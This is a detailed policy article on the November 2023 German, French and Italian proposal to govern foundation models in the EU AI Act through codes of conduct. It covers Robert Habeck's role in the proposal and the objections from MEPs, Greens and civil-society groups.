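# Criticism of Robert Habeck and the German government over foundation models in the EU AI Act

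## What Germany proposed in November 2023, and Habeck's part in it

In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed that the EU's planned AI Act leave foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Negotiators hoped to finish the law within weeks. Members of the European Parliament, civil society groups and some Greens objected. The objections from Greens were awkward for Robert Habeck, the Green politician who was Germany's vice-chancellor and economy minister. His ministry shared responsibility for the law with the digital ministry of Volker Wissing, a member of the liberal FDP.

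### The law, the models and the talks

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its basic design comes from product safety law, so it regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The Act bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as policing, credit and education, and imposes few or no duties on most others.

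Foundation models fit that design badly because they have no single purpose. A developer trains one on broad data, and other companies, known as downstream developers, then adapt it to their own tasks. For example, ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI built on its GPT-4 model, and a bank could build a loan-screening tool on the same model. The three governments wanted the law to distinguish between models and applications. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that their plan would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

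The member states and Parliament had each tried to cover such models in the Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet every obligation for high-risk systems. Parliament's version of June 2023 added the term "foundation model" and set obligations for all such models, whatever their risk category.

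The trilogue began with two versions of the text. In a trilogue, negotiators for Parliament and the Council meet the Commission behind closed doors to settle one text, which both institutions must then approve. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for all the member states. Spain held it in late 2023 and could not easily proceed without Germany, France and Italy. Those three countries have close to half the EU's population and, with any one other member state, could block a deal.

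On 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed to have agreed on a tiered approach, with light duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) called this "initial progress" in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The Spanish presidency turned the approach into a draft. French, German and Italian representatives objected in a Council working party on 9 November, and the talks with Parliament reached deadlock the next day, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The next trilogue was due on 6 December.

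### The non-paper

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, is a non-paper, an informal position paper that governments circulate during negotiations. It is two pages long, written in uneven English, and has no minister's name on it.

The governments welcomed the AI Act as a whole. They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, so they asked to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems and accepted regulation of the systems. For the models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed to rely, "in the meantime", on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. The governments also rejected a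 two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason.

The compulsory part was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. Every foundation model would need one, with the information needed to understand how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments listed examples such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The rest of the content would follow the developers' own best practices. The cards had to address "some level of transparency and security", but the governments did not specify the level.

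The proposed supervision was even less strict. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

Under the proposal, developers would have faced no sanctions during an initial observation period, whose length the governments left open. Even if a developer's breaches of the transparency requirements were repeatedly observed and reported in that period, and the developer failed to correct them, no fine would have followed. A sanction system "could" then be set up, but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. This would presumably have required new legislation and taken years.

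The word "mandatory" therefore overstated the plan, since a developer who published a thin card, or none, faced little more than publicity. Press accounts added some confusion. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, described commitments that were voluntary but binding on providers that signed up, whereas the non-paper makes the card compulsory for every model and includes no penalty.

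### The argument for it

The legal part of Germany's case predated the non-paper. In August 2023 the Left Party's group in the Bundestag asked whether foundation models should count as high-risk. The federal government replied that it did not currently think so, because such models lack the specific purpose that could put a system on the high-risk list (Bundesregierung, 2023). To address risks from the models' availability, it pointed to the Council's rules for general-purpose AI *systems*. It wanted requirements for generative AI to be proportionate, workable along the value chain and unlikely to deter European developers. It added that its review was still under way.

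Both Agence Europe and Meyer called the November paper a U-turn. That is fair relative to the tiered approach, which had looked settled in October. But German doubts about regulating models as such predated the paper by at least ten weeks. The government had left the question open in August, and in November it ruled out everything for models except model cards and codes of conduct.

Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, opposed strict rules for models on practical grounds. In Bitkom's *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023), a statement from the day before the December trilogue, he argued that developers cannot anticipate a model's many uses, so they cannot effectively assess and reduce its risks. He also argued that models change so quickly that rigid rules would soon be obsolete, whereas a code that companies,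 researchers and civil society write together can change with them. Two weeks earlier, in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), he had criticised the tiers for classifying models by size, which he said does not measure risk. He warned against haste, citing the EU's data protection law, which was still causing legal uncertainty after five years.

Unforeseeable uses are a good argument against duties that depend on the use, because a developer in Heidelberg cannot know what a hospital in Lisbon will do with its model. The argument is weaker against duties to test and document the model itself, as the three governments partly conceded when they named bias studies and red-teaming as contents for a model card.

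The rest of the case concerned industry. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November, the day before the non-paper, that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose two tiers. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, France and Germany argued that home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer. Compliance costs weigh more on a small firm such as Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had 61 employees at the time, than on OpenAI, which had 1,200. Wissing also made a strategic argument. In Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023), he said that Germany had to master AI itself and not merely import it, and he compared this to the country's experience of depending on foreign medicines in the pandemic. He also said that he wanted neither a race to regulate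 nor a race to deregulate.

German AI companies did not all want the same thing. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small and young firms, shared the governments' focus on applications and rejected tiers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. But many of its members build on other companies' models. The association feared that without proper documentation from the developer, a downstream firm in a high-risk field would carry a liability it could not manage, and that customers would move to developers rich enough to indemnify them. It therefore asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers, and backed the Commission's compromise proposal to that extent. This objection is awkward for the competitiveness argument because it comes from the industry that the three governments wanted to protect. Light rules for models would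 have helped the few European firms that train them, but might have hurt the many that use them.

### Aleph Alpha

The best known of those few in Germany was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up with a language model called Luminous. On 6 November 2023, three days before the working party met, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced an investment of more than 500 million dollars from a group that included SAP, Bosch and the retail group Schwarz. Habeck presented the news with its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis. Bergen (2024) reported in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement outside* that Andrulis was also meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently in this period. Bergen found that 300 million euros of the announced sum was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and only 110 million was equity.

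Aleph Alpha declared little lobbying. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists spending of 30,001 to 40,000 euros for 2023 and about a third of one full-time post. The company first registered on 17 August 2023 and described its lobbying as talks with the government and members of the Bundestag on subjects including AI regulation. It was also represented by Bitkom and the German AI Association, as a member of both.

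Such figures leave out the occasions when officials approached the company. In one briefing, staff at the economy ministry (BMWK) recommended Aleph Alpha for a round table with the heads of large German corporations. According to another paper, available through the transparency platform FragDenStaat, officials were interested because Germany would have little influence over the quality of foundation models or their fit with regulation if it had none of its own, and because Luminous was one of the country's relative successes.

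Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, made a stronger claim, alleging that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been decisive after months of pressure from the big American companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* likewise accused the two start-ups of pressing their national governments. On the French side, critics named Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron who ran Mistral's EU relations. For Germany, it is documented that Aleph Alpha had ministers' attention and agreed with the government's position. After the December deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) said that it had always favoured "a moderate regulatory approach". It remains an allegation that its lobbying produced the German position. The government's answer of August already contained the core of the reasoning, although Aleph Alpha was lobbying by then too.

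### What Habeck himself said

Wissing, not Habeck, told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology," the most quoted line of the affair. Habeck expressed a similar view in his own statements, the earliest of which came almost three weeks before the non-paper.

On 30 October 2023, six days after the trilogue that had seemed to settle the tiers, Habeck met the French and Italian ministers Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso in Rome. Their joint press release, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published under the title *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, presents him as "closely aligned" with both on the need for innovation-friendly regulation, "including general purpose AI". He said rules belong where specific risks arise in application. The three ministers also committed to "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens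 on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to ...", a phrase the non-paper repeats almost word for word. Habeck had therefore agreed on the general line with France and Italy before the three delegations objected in Brussels. The release contains nothing about codes of conduct or sanctions.

A week later, at Aleph Alpha's press conference, he said that Europe would not have won much with "the best regulation but no European companies", according to The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023). He made the same point in Bitkom's podcast, warning that over-regulation could leave Europe with the best traffic rules and no traffic. Qatar Tribune's *Germany's Habeck urges sensible AI rules ahead of digital summit* (2023) dated the podcast interview's release to 20 November, but Bitkom (2023) had announced it as available on the 17th, a day before the non-paper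 circulated.

Habeck gave his fullest defence at the government's Digital Summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November. Civil society speakers there demanded binding rules for the underlying technology, and Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI* gives his reply in English translation. He said that anything can be misused, giving the example of electricity, which can power an electric chair or a medical device. He also said that Europe had to possess a technology before it could commit it to European values, and that regulation must not go so far "that in the end only Elon Musk remains". The electricity comparison only partly supports him, since governments regulate power stations and grids as well as appliances. The official summit release (BMWK, 2023) quotes him on digital sovereignty but does not mention foundation models.

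His ministry was more directly involved than those speeches suggest. It sent the August answer to the Bundestag on the government's behalf, and in November it told Reuters that laws should regulate AI's application and not AI itself. Franziska Brantner, a Green and Habeck's parliamentary state secretary, presented the November text as joint work, telling Reuters "We have developed a proposal" that could balance the opportunities of AI against its risks. It is therefore fair to hold Habeck to the principle of regulating applications, which he defended publicly in his own words. He did not discuss the model cards, the rejection of two tiers or the postponed sanctions in any of these statements, but he shares responsibility for those parts of the proposal with Wissing, the other minister in charge of the file.

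## Objections from the Parliament's negotiators and the split among the Greens

The members of the European Parliament (MEPs) negotiating the AI Act already had a text, adopted by Parliament on 14 June 2023, that placed legal duties on every developer of a foundation model. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the law for the Greens, was among the MEPs who rejected the three governments' alternative, although his party ran one of the ministries behind it.

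### What Parliament had voted for

Before the vote, Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* set out the duties that two parliamentary committees had drafted for developers of foundation models. A developer would have had to show that, before and during development, it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to meet standards for data governance, performance, cybersecurity and sustainability, register the model in an EU database, and give companies that built on the model detailed documentation and clear instructions. Developers of generative models would have had to make clear when a machine had produced content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

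Parliament wanted to oblige developers of foundation models to look for risks and reduce them. This went far beyond the three governments' proposal that developers use model cards to report the tests they had run. Parliament's requirements were still lighter than the full regime for high-risk AI, which would have applied only where someone built the model directly into a high-risk system.

Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, raised an objection similar to the one the German government made later. He pointed out that any developer could already use more than 150,000 open-source models, so he thought it more realistic to regulate the outcomes of their use than to put each model through fixed conformity checks. This is a good argument against a law that treats all models alike, but a much weaker one against strict rules for the few companies able to train something like GPT-4.

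Parliament had begun to give up equal duties for all models before November. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, governments in the Council worried that the duties were too broad, and the Commission proposed two tiers as a compromise. The negotiators seemed to accept tiers in October. Germany, France and Italy were therefore objecting to a compromise in which Parliament had already made this concession.

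Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* described Parliament's June text as a code of conduct that would bind only prominent, mostly American providers. That description fits the later tiers better, because the June text covered every provider. The article also gives a reason for opposing tiers that the non-paper leaves out. The three governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if those providers were exempt from the rules.

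### What the negotiators objected to

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead its work on a law. He refused "light self-regulation for the most powerful models", according to *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*, a report for the Italian news agency ANSA (Briganti, 2023). He mainly argued that the three governments' proposal gave companies no reason to respect rules they had set for themselves, so the law needed "clear obligations" that authorities could enforce with sanctions. He was willing to limit these obligations to fewer models.

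Benifei also pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and taken him back within days. In his view, this showed how unstable the companies behind the most powerful models were. The evidence is indirect, because the affair was not about a broken code of conduct. It is still relevant to any scheme that relies on companies keeping their promises, since new management may not feel bound by its predecessor's commitments. The point about incentives is stronger, because the non-paper postponed all sanctions.

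Lagodinsky, a German Green, was a shadow rapporteur, one of the MEPs who follow a law for political groups other than the lead rapporteur's. He told Brussels Signal that self-regulation was not a good enough answer to the concerns about "these high-impact AI systems". He wanted transparent and future-proof rules that also gave the technology "enough room to develop in Europe", which he said Parliament's proposal offered. Habeck also wanted European models, so the two Greens disagreed mainly about whether binding duties would hinder their development. In his published remarks, Lagodinsky did not explain why a firm of Aleph Alpha's size could meet those duties. His reference to "high-impact" systems suggests that he was thinking mainly of larger developers.

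His Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak, of GroenLinks, was blunter. She told TIME on 14 November, four days before the non-paper, that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models" and perhaps some transparency for the bigger ones. "That's an absolute no go," she said. So she also objected to the treatment of smaller models, on which Benifei was willing to compromise.

The other rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, was more guarded. At a data protection congress in Brussels on 15 November, he called foundation models the "most difficult" of the open issues and said there were "strong forces at play here", IAPP reported. He said that Parliament wanted neither to under-regulate nor to over-regulate them, and that he was convinced the negotiators would find a way.

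Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote on X that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Resistance therefore ranged from the Greens to the centre-right, and domestic rivalry explains only part of it. Benifei's party was in opposition in Rome, so he risked nothing politically by attacking the Italian government's position. Tudorache, however, sat in the same parliamentary group as Macron's party and Wissing's FDP.

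Voss's party, the Christian Democrats, was in opposition in Berlin and had good reason to attack the government, but its members in the Bundestag did so from the opposite side to Voss. On 15 November 2023 Reinhard Brandl, speaking for the party in the digital committee, said that 73 per cent of large models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. He thought it more useful to discuss how Europe could produce more models than how to regulate the few it had, according to the Bundestag's minutes, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). A month later his colleague Thomas Jarzombek complained that the final deal smothered foundation models in bureaucracy. The Christian Democrats were therefore divided between Brussels and Berlin much as the Greens were, which suggests that a politician's institution mattered at least as much as their party.

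### From the walkout to a partial offer

Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together on Friday 10 November, before the non-paper existed. Table.Media reported that they left because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate, while Brussels Signal reported that they objected to changing the basic concepts of the law. The two explanations are compatible, since the presidency had lost its mandate when the three governments turned against the tiers the day before. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, was among those who left. He told IAPP that he would have given the law a 10 per cent chance at most at that point, but that by the following Wednesday he was back up to 50 per cent.

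The non-paper then set the talks back again. A meeting of the shadow rapporteurs planned for Monday 20 November did not take place, and Table.Media reported that the proposal had met with rejection in Parliament. The Commission had meanwhile drafted a weaker compromise, dated 19 November. It kept two tiers, but the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. MEPs discussed it with Commission and Council officials on 21 November but reached no formal agreement. Two officials who attended told TIME that they expected further negotiations to centre on the draft. Within days, the three governments had moved the starting point of the talks in their direction, although they had not won acceptance for their own text.

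By 27 November Parliament's negotiators were ready to accept a code of conduct, but only alongside binding duties. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, developers would have to pass on the technical information that other companies needed to comply with the Act. Models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, would face binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact. A future EU AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the model itself. The MEPs also suggested classifying models by criteria that could change with the technology, and exempting models used in basic research.

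This was a concession compared with June, because the heavier duties would now apply to only some developers. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress. The member states' ambassadors were to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December, five days before the decisive trilogue.

Besides foundation models, the negotiators were divided over police use of facial recognition and over how to share enforcement between the EU and the member states. Tudorache said that they had to solve all three issues in parallel. The German government was relatively close to Parliament on facial recognition, because it wanted an EU-wide ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Greens in Berlin and Brussels could therefore work together on facial recognition while opposing each other on foundation models.

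### The Greens in Berlin

The press quoted Wissing more than any other German minister, but his ministry did not formally lead on the law. Benjamin Brake, a head of department there, told the digital committee on 15 November that the economy and justice ministries were in charge of the AI Act, while his own ministry handled the G7 talks on AI. The justice minister, Marco Buschmann, belonged to the FDP, like Wissing. Although Wissing insisted in December that he and his ministry had played an important part, this division of labour puts more of the responsibility on Habeck's ministry than Wissing's prominence suggests.

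Three Greens spoke for that ministry on the issue: Habeck himself, his state secretary Franziska Brantner, and Anna Christmann, its commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups. Christmann was also a member of the Bundestag, and the minutes list her as a substitute member of the committee that questioned her. On 15 November she called the government's position on foundation models very clear. It wanted to separate the development of models from their application, and to ask developers for transparency and some general information. She presented this as common ground with Parliament. Parliament did want transparency, but it also wanted a duty to find and reduce risks, which she did not mention. Joana Cotar, an independent member, then asked about the accusation that Germany was shielding national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann answered that the government wanted the best conditions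 for developing AI models in Europe, and that it had no other position.

The Greens in the Bundestag stood somewhere between the ministry and the MEPs. Their position is clearest in the committee minutes of 8 November, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The committee was debating a Left Party motion to class all foundation models as high-risk. Tabea Rößner, speaking for the Greens, rejected this as going too far and asked for a balanced and more flexible solution. But she also praised the Green MEPs' proposals and said that her group supported them. She compared their approach to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that puts its strictest duties on the largest online platforms. In effect she was defending tiered rules, which German officials helped to defeat in Brussels the next day.

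In the same debate Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP thanked Christmann for the government's statement on foundation models, because he feared that over-regulation would drive their development out of Europe. Christmann was a Green official, and the policy he praised was at odds with the one the Green group had just endorsed, but nobody in the room remarked on this. The Greens and every other group except the Left then voted to recommend rejecting the motion.

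A week later, the dispute had become public and Christmann was before the committee again. Rößner asked about open-source models and the growing number of international forums on AI. Her Green colleague Tobias Bacherle asked about China and the safety summit that the British government had just held. Neither questioned the ministry's line on foundation models, but Brandl and Cotar did. The two Greens' silence does not prove that they agreed with the ministry, because the summit was one of the official topics, each group had only three minutes per round, and members of a governing coalition would be expected to avoid such questions in a public session.

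By 13 December the negotiators in Brussels had reached a deal, and Brantner defended the non-paper before the committee. According to the Bundestag's minutes (*Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023), she said that the government had never wanted to keep models out of the law altogether. She said it had wanted smaller developers to meet their obligations mainly through codes of practice, as the deal now provided, and that the paper had noticeably influenced the result. The proposal she described was milder than the non-paper, which had rejected the two tiers that the deal now contained.

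Rößner welcomed the deal because it created legal certainty, and asked how Germany would organise its enforcement. Bacherle thanked the ministries for averting some blockades in the negotiations, but did not say which. Germany had itself been one of the three governments responsible for the deadlock over foundation models.

Much of the division came from the offices these politicians held. Lagodinsky had to defend a position that Parliament had voted for, and he was not bound by the coalition in Berlin. Habeck's ministry was responsible for industry and start-ups, and it had to agree its position with the Social Democrats and the FDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had also committed himself, saying after a joint cabinet meeting with France in October that the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe". A Green minister who sided with the Green MEPs would have had to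 break with both coalition partners in the last weeks of the negotiation.

But coalition duty explains the Bundestag Greens' restraint better than it explains the ministry's conduct. When Brandl asked who had written the non-paper, Brantner traced it to the meeting of the three economy ministers in Rome, which Habeck had attended. A justice ministry official stressed that the paper was the work of the whole government, not of one ministry. Both statements can be true, since Habeck's ministry helped to start the initiative and the rest of the government then adopted it.

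The MEPs rejected a policy that Habeck's ministry had helped to write, but none of them named him in their statements. Van Sparrentak was attacking the Council, and Lagodinsky was attacking self-regulation. No criticism of Habeck by name from a Green MEP has come to light, nor has any statement on the dispute from November or December 2023 by Alexandra Geese, another German Green MEP who works on digital policy. This is weak evidence that they held back on purpose, because a social media post or a remark in a German newspaper is easy to miss. Still, the available evidence does not support the claim that Green MEPs attacked Habeck personally.

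### The party after the law passed

Once the Act was law, the Greens in the ministry defended it. In 2025 Christmann, still the ministry's commissioner, addressed calls to reopen the Act in a keynote at DMEA, a trade fair for digital health. DMEA's *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act* quotes her as saying that reopening it was "not my personal recommendation", because a new debate would leave everyone with years of legal uncertainty. She thought that trustworthy AI could become a European mark of quality. She had made a similar argument for legal certainty in November 2023, when she told the committee that companies needed a finished law above all, even though her government was then contesting part of it.

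Geese spoke more sharply in April 2025, in *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* (2025), an interview with the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Greens. "We strongly criticise the current tendency to water it down," she said of the Act, although she also wanted European companies to be able to apply it easily. Like Habeck, she worried about dependence on American companies, whose models carry values that Europe does not control, but she drew different conclusions. She thought Europe had fallen behind in digital technology because its investors had long avoided start-ups, and that no single European company could compete with the American or Chinese ones, so she backed a public network of supercomputers. If she is right about the cause, lighter rules for Aleph Alpha or Mistral would have done little to close the gap.

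In October 2025, the Green group in the Bundestag, by then in opposition, defended the Act in the motion *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). The group called on the government to press in Brussels for the Act to take effect in full and on its original timetable. Brantner, who had helped to present the non-paper two years earlier, signed the motion. The group also reversed Habeck's argument about sovereignty, warning that delays or cuts in implementing the Act would endanger Europe's technological independence.

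According to Table.Media's *Healthcare package* (2025), Lagodinsky criticised the Commission in December 2025 for changing the scope of the Act through a package of health legislation, which he called undemocratic and opaque. By then Greens in both capitals were defending the same law, though they had not necessarily settled their old disagreement. The October motion deals mainly with supervision in Germany, facial recognition and AI agents. It contains no specific demands on foundation models and does not mention the 2023 paper.

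## Objections from AI-safety, human-rights and digital-rights groups

After the non-paper of 18 November 2023, the three governments also faced criticism from outside Parliament. AI-safety organisations, human-rights groups, academics, data protection authorities and small businesses wanted binding rules, in most cases for at least the largest model developers. Their reasons differed, and the small-business lobby agreed with part of the non-paper.

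### The letters and statements

AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) is an open letter of 26 November to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, asked the three leaders to give up self-regulation. Sixteen others signed, most of them academics, including the AI researchers Raja Chatila and Virginia Dignum. The institute is an offshoot of Atomium, a Brussels organisation for science, media and democracy that Baracchi Bonvicini also leads. On the day of the December trilogue, Baracchi Bonvicini (2023) wrote in *The fight for the AI Act is a clear case of defending* that the three countries' positions served "non-European interests". He gave no evidence for this, and the two companies most often named as beneficiaries, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, are European.

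On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government. Jascha Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, quoted their warning in Verfassungsblog that if the law dropped foundation models, a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". He did not name the signatories, so the quotation does not show how many experts shared this concern.

At about the same time, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities jointly opposed the self-regulation that the German government favoured. They argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, according to Table.Media's *German data protection authorities call for regulation of basic model*.

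Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* describes a letter that the digital-rights campaign and five other organisations sent to the Italian government and parliament. The groups asked why Italy, which has many open-source companies, was siding with two countries intent on protecting their own industries.

Most of this criticism concerned governments rather than Habeck. The letter of 26 November was addressed to Scholz, and the published statements of the main safety and rights groups do not mention Habeck. However, he heard the demand for binding rules in person from civil society speakers at the Jena summit.

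### What each group feared

The AI-safety groups worried about what the most powerful models might be able to do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warned in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that humans might lose control of future models. It also objected that small firms building everyday applications would face government rules while the developers of the riskiest technology regulated themselves.

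Daniel Privitera, head of KIRA, a German centre for AI risks, told Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on 7 December that less advanced models could also carry significant risks, and he called for basic safety and cybersecurity duties for all models.

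Human-rights groups were more concerned about harm that was already happening. In Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations*, Secretary General Agnes Callamard said that states were using AI to assess welfare claims, monitor public spaces and predict who would commit a crime, and that marginalised groups suffered most. These are all applications of AI, which the three governments still wanted to regulate, so her examples support a strong AI Act but do not show that foundation models need their own rules. Her complaint that a handful of companies wanted to set the terms of the law was more relevant to the dispute.

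AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, had drafted amendments with the University of Amsterdam. According to Eulerpool's *Critical two weeks directional switches for Germany*, these included a compulsory assessment of AI's impact on human rights and guaranteed access to data for researchers and civil society.

Small firms feared duties that they could not meet. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, many of which build on other companies' models. Its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized firms that develop models. But the alliance wanted independent assessors to check the dominant models, which it proposed to identify by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. Baracchi Bonvicini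 cited the alliance's 45,000 members in support of regulating foundation models, but the alliance's position was narrower than the Parliament text he defended, which covered every developer.

### Where the risks arise

The critics mainly argued that companies building on a foundation model cannot remove some of its flaws. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, compared a flawed model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. She said it made little sense to force filters on every household and leave the spring alone, and she wanted rules for both the spring and the households. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued that bias in training data increases discriminatory results whatever the application builder does.

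The argument predated the non-paper. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, researchers from several institutes and 57 other signatories had urged the EU not to exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI.

The government's best reply was that the use of a model determines the risk. Schwartmann (2023), a German legal scholar, argued in slides for a talk that the maker of a hammer is not responsible when someone commits murder with it, and that nobody can train a foundation model so that it never breaks the law. The second point is true, but a model developer, unlike a hammer maker, can still prevent many violations by filtering the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests.

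Wachter tried to turn the argument about unforeseeable uses against the governments. She said that a technology is high-risk by definition if nobody can foresee its risks. This goes too far, because the same reasoning would make an ordinary computer high-risk.

The government's reply works well for harm that depends on context. Whether a welfare office treats claimants fairly, for example, depends largely on what it asks the system to do and whether officials check the results. But the reply doesn't work well when someone uses a model directly to write malware, because there is no application builder for the law to regulate. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, so OpenAI would have had some duties for ChatGPT, but they proposed little for models that anyone can download. Hacker pointed to research showing that users can remove the safeguards from such models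 quickly and cheaply. He even wanted to ban the open release of models whose training took more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, though he admitted this might be unpopular.

### Codes without penalties

Critics most often cited X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code of practice on disinformation earlier in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, Hacker and Wachter all used it to show that a company can abandon a code when it loses interest. Wachter called the proposal a *lex imperfecta*, the legal term for a rule without a penalty, and said that companies' only incentive was to ignore it. The AI4People letter argued that the scheme would reward companies that took the risk of not investing in safeguards, at the expense of competitors that did invest.

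The governments could reply that their scheme was not voluntary in the way the disinformation code was. Model cards were compulsory, and penalties could follow later. This answers the less precise criticisms. The Future of Life Institute was wrong that the three countries wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". Bareis overstated his case in describing the plan as lofty principles with no external check, since a governance body could have checked the model cards. The AI4People letter was more careful, criticising codes of conduct "even when mandatory".

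But the reply does not answer the main objection, because the checks and later penalties were only possibilities. In one respect, the non-paper's proposal was even weaker than the rules X faced. After X left the disinformation code, it still had to obey the Digital Services Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines. The three governments proposed no comparable law to back their codes for models.

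The DIHK, Germany's national association of chambers of commerce, also had doubts. It described the G7 code of conduct, a possible basis for the non-paper's codes, as an important first step but said it should not replace transparency requirements for foundation models. The DIHK asked for reliable, binding rules so that all companies would compete under the same conditions.

### What a model card would have added

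Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and many developers already used them, so the Future of Life Institute concluded that writing them into the Act would change nothing. It also objected that developers would write their own cards without an independent check. It preferred the documentation in Parliament's text, which would also cover foreseeable risks and what the developer had done about them.

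Compulsory model cards might have forced OpenAI to publish information that it preferred to keep secret, provided that someone enforced the requirement, so the claim that they would change nothing is too strong. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, and the three governments had the number of parameters on their list of items for the card. According to Don't Spy EU, German and French industry federations also feared that disclosing the use of protected training data would endanger trade secrets.

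The objection to self-reporting is stronger, but it also applies to much of the AI Act. Wachter objected that under most of the law, developers would certify themselves against standards written mainly by industry. Only two civil society organisations took part in drafting those standards, and they had no vote. She therefore wanted people to be able to complain when a developer broke the rules, as Parliament had proposed. She also doubted that red-teaming was enough. She compared a tester who can only put questions to a model to an inspector who interviews the doorman and never searches the house. She and Hacker both wanted approved independent researchers to have access to the models, similar to the access the Digital Services Act gives researchers to data from large online platforms.

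### The burden on firms that use models

Hacker thought the German position failed on its own economic terms because compliance work would fall on companies that used the models, and Europe had far more of those than developers. The German AI Association had been worried about much the same thing. Hacker called the governments' reasoning a *Milchmädchenrechnung*, a naive calculation.

Bareis made the broader claim that the proposal shifted "all compliance and liability costs" to users of the models. That is inaccurate, because under every version of the Act a company that built a high-risk application had to meet the duties for that application. The non-paper would have left the company with less help in meeting those duties, but it did not create them.

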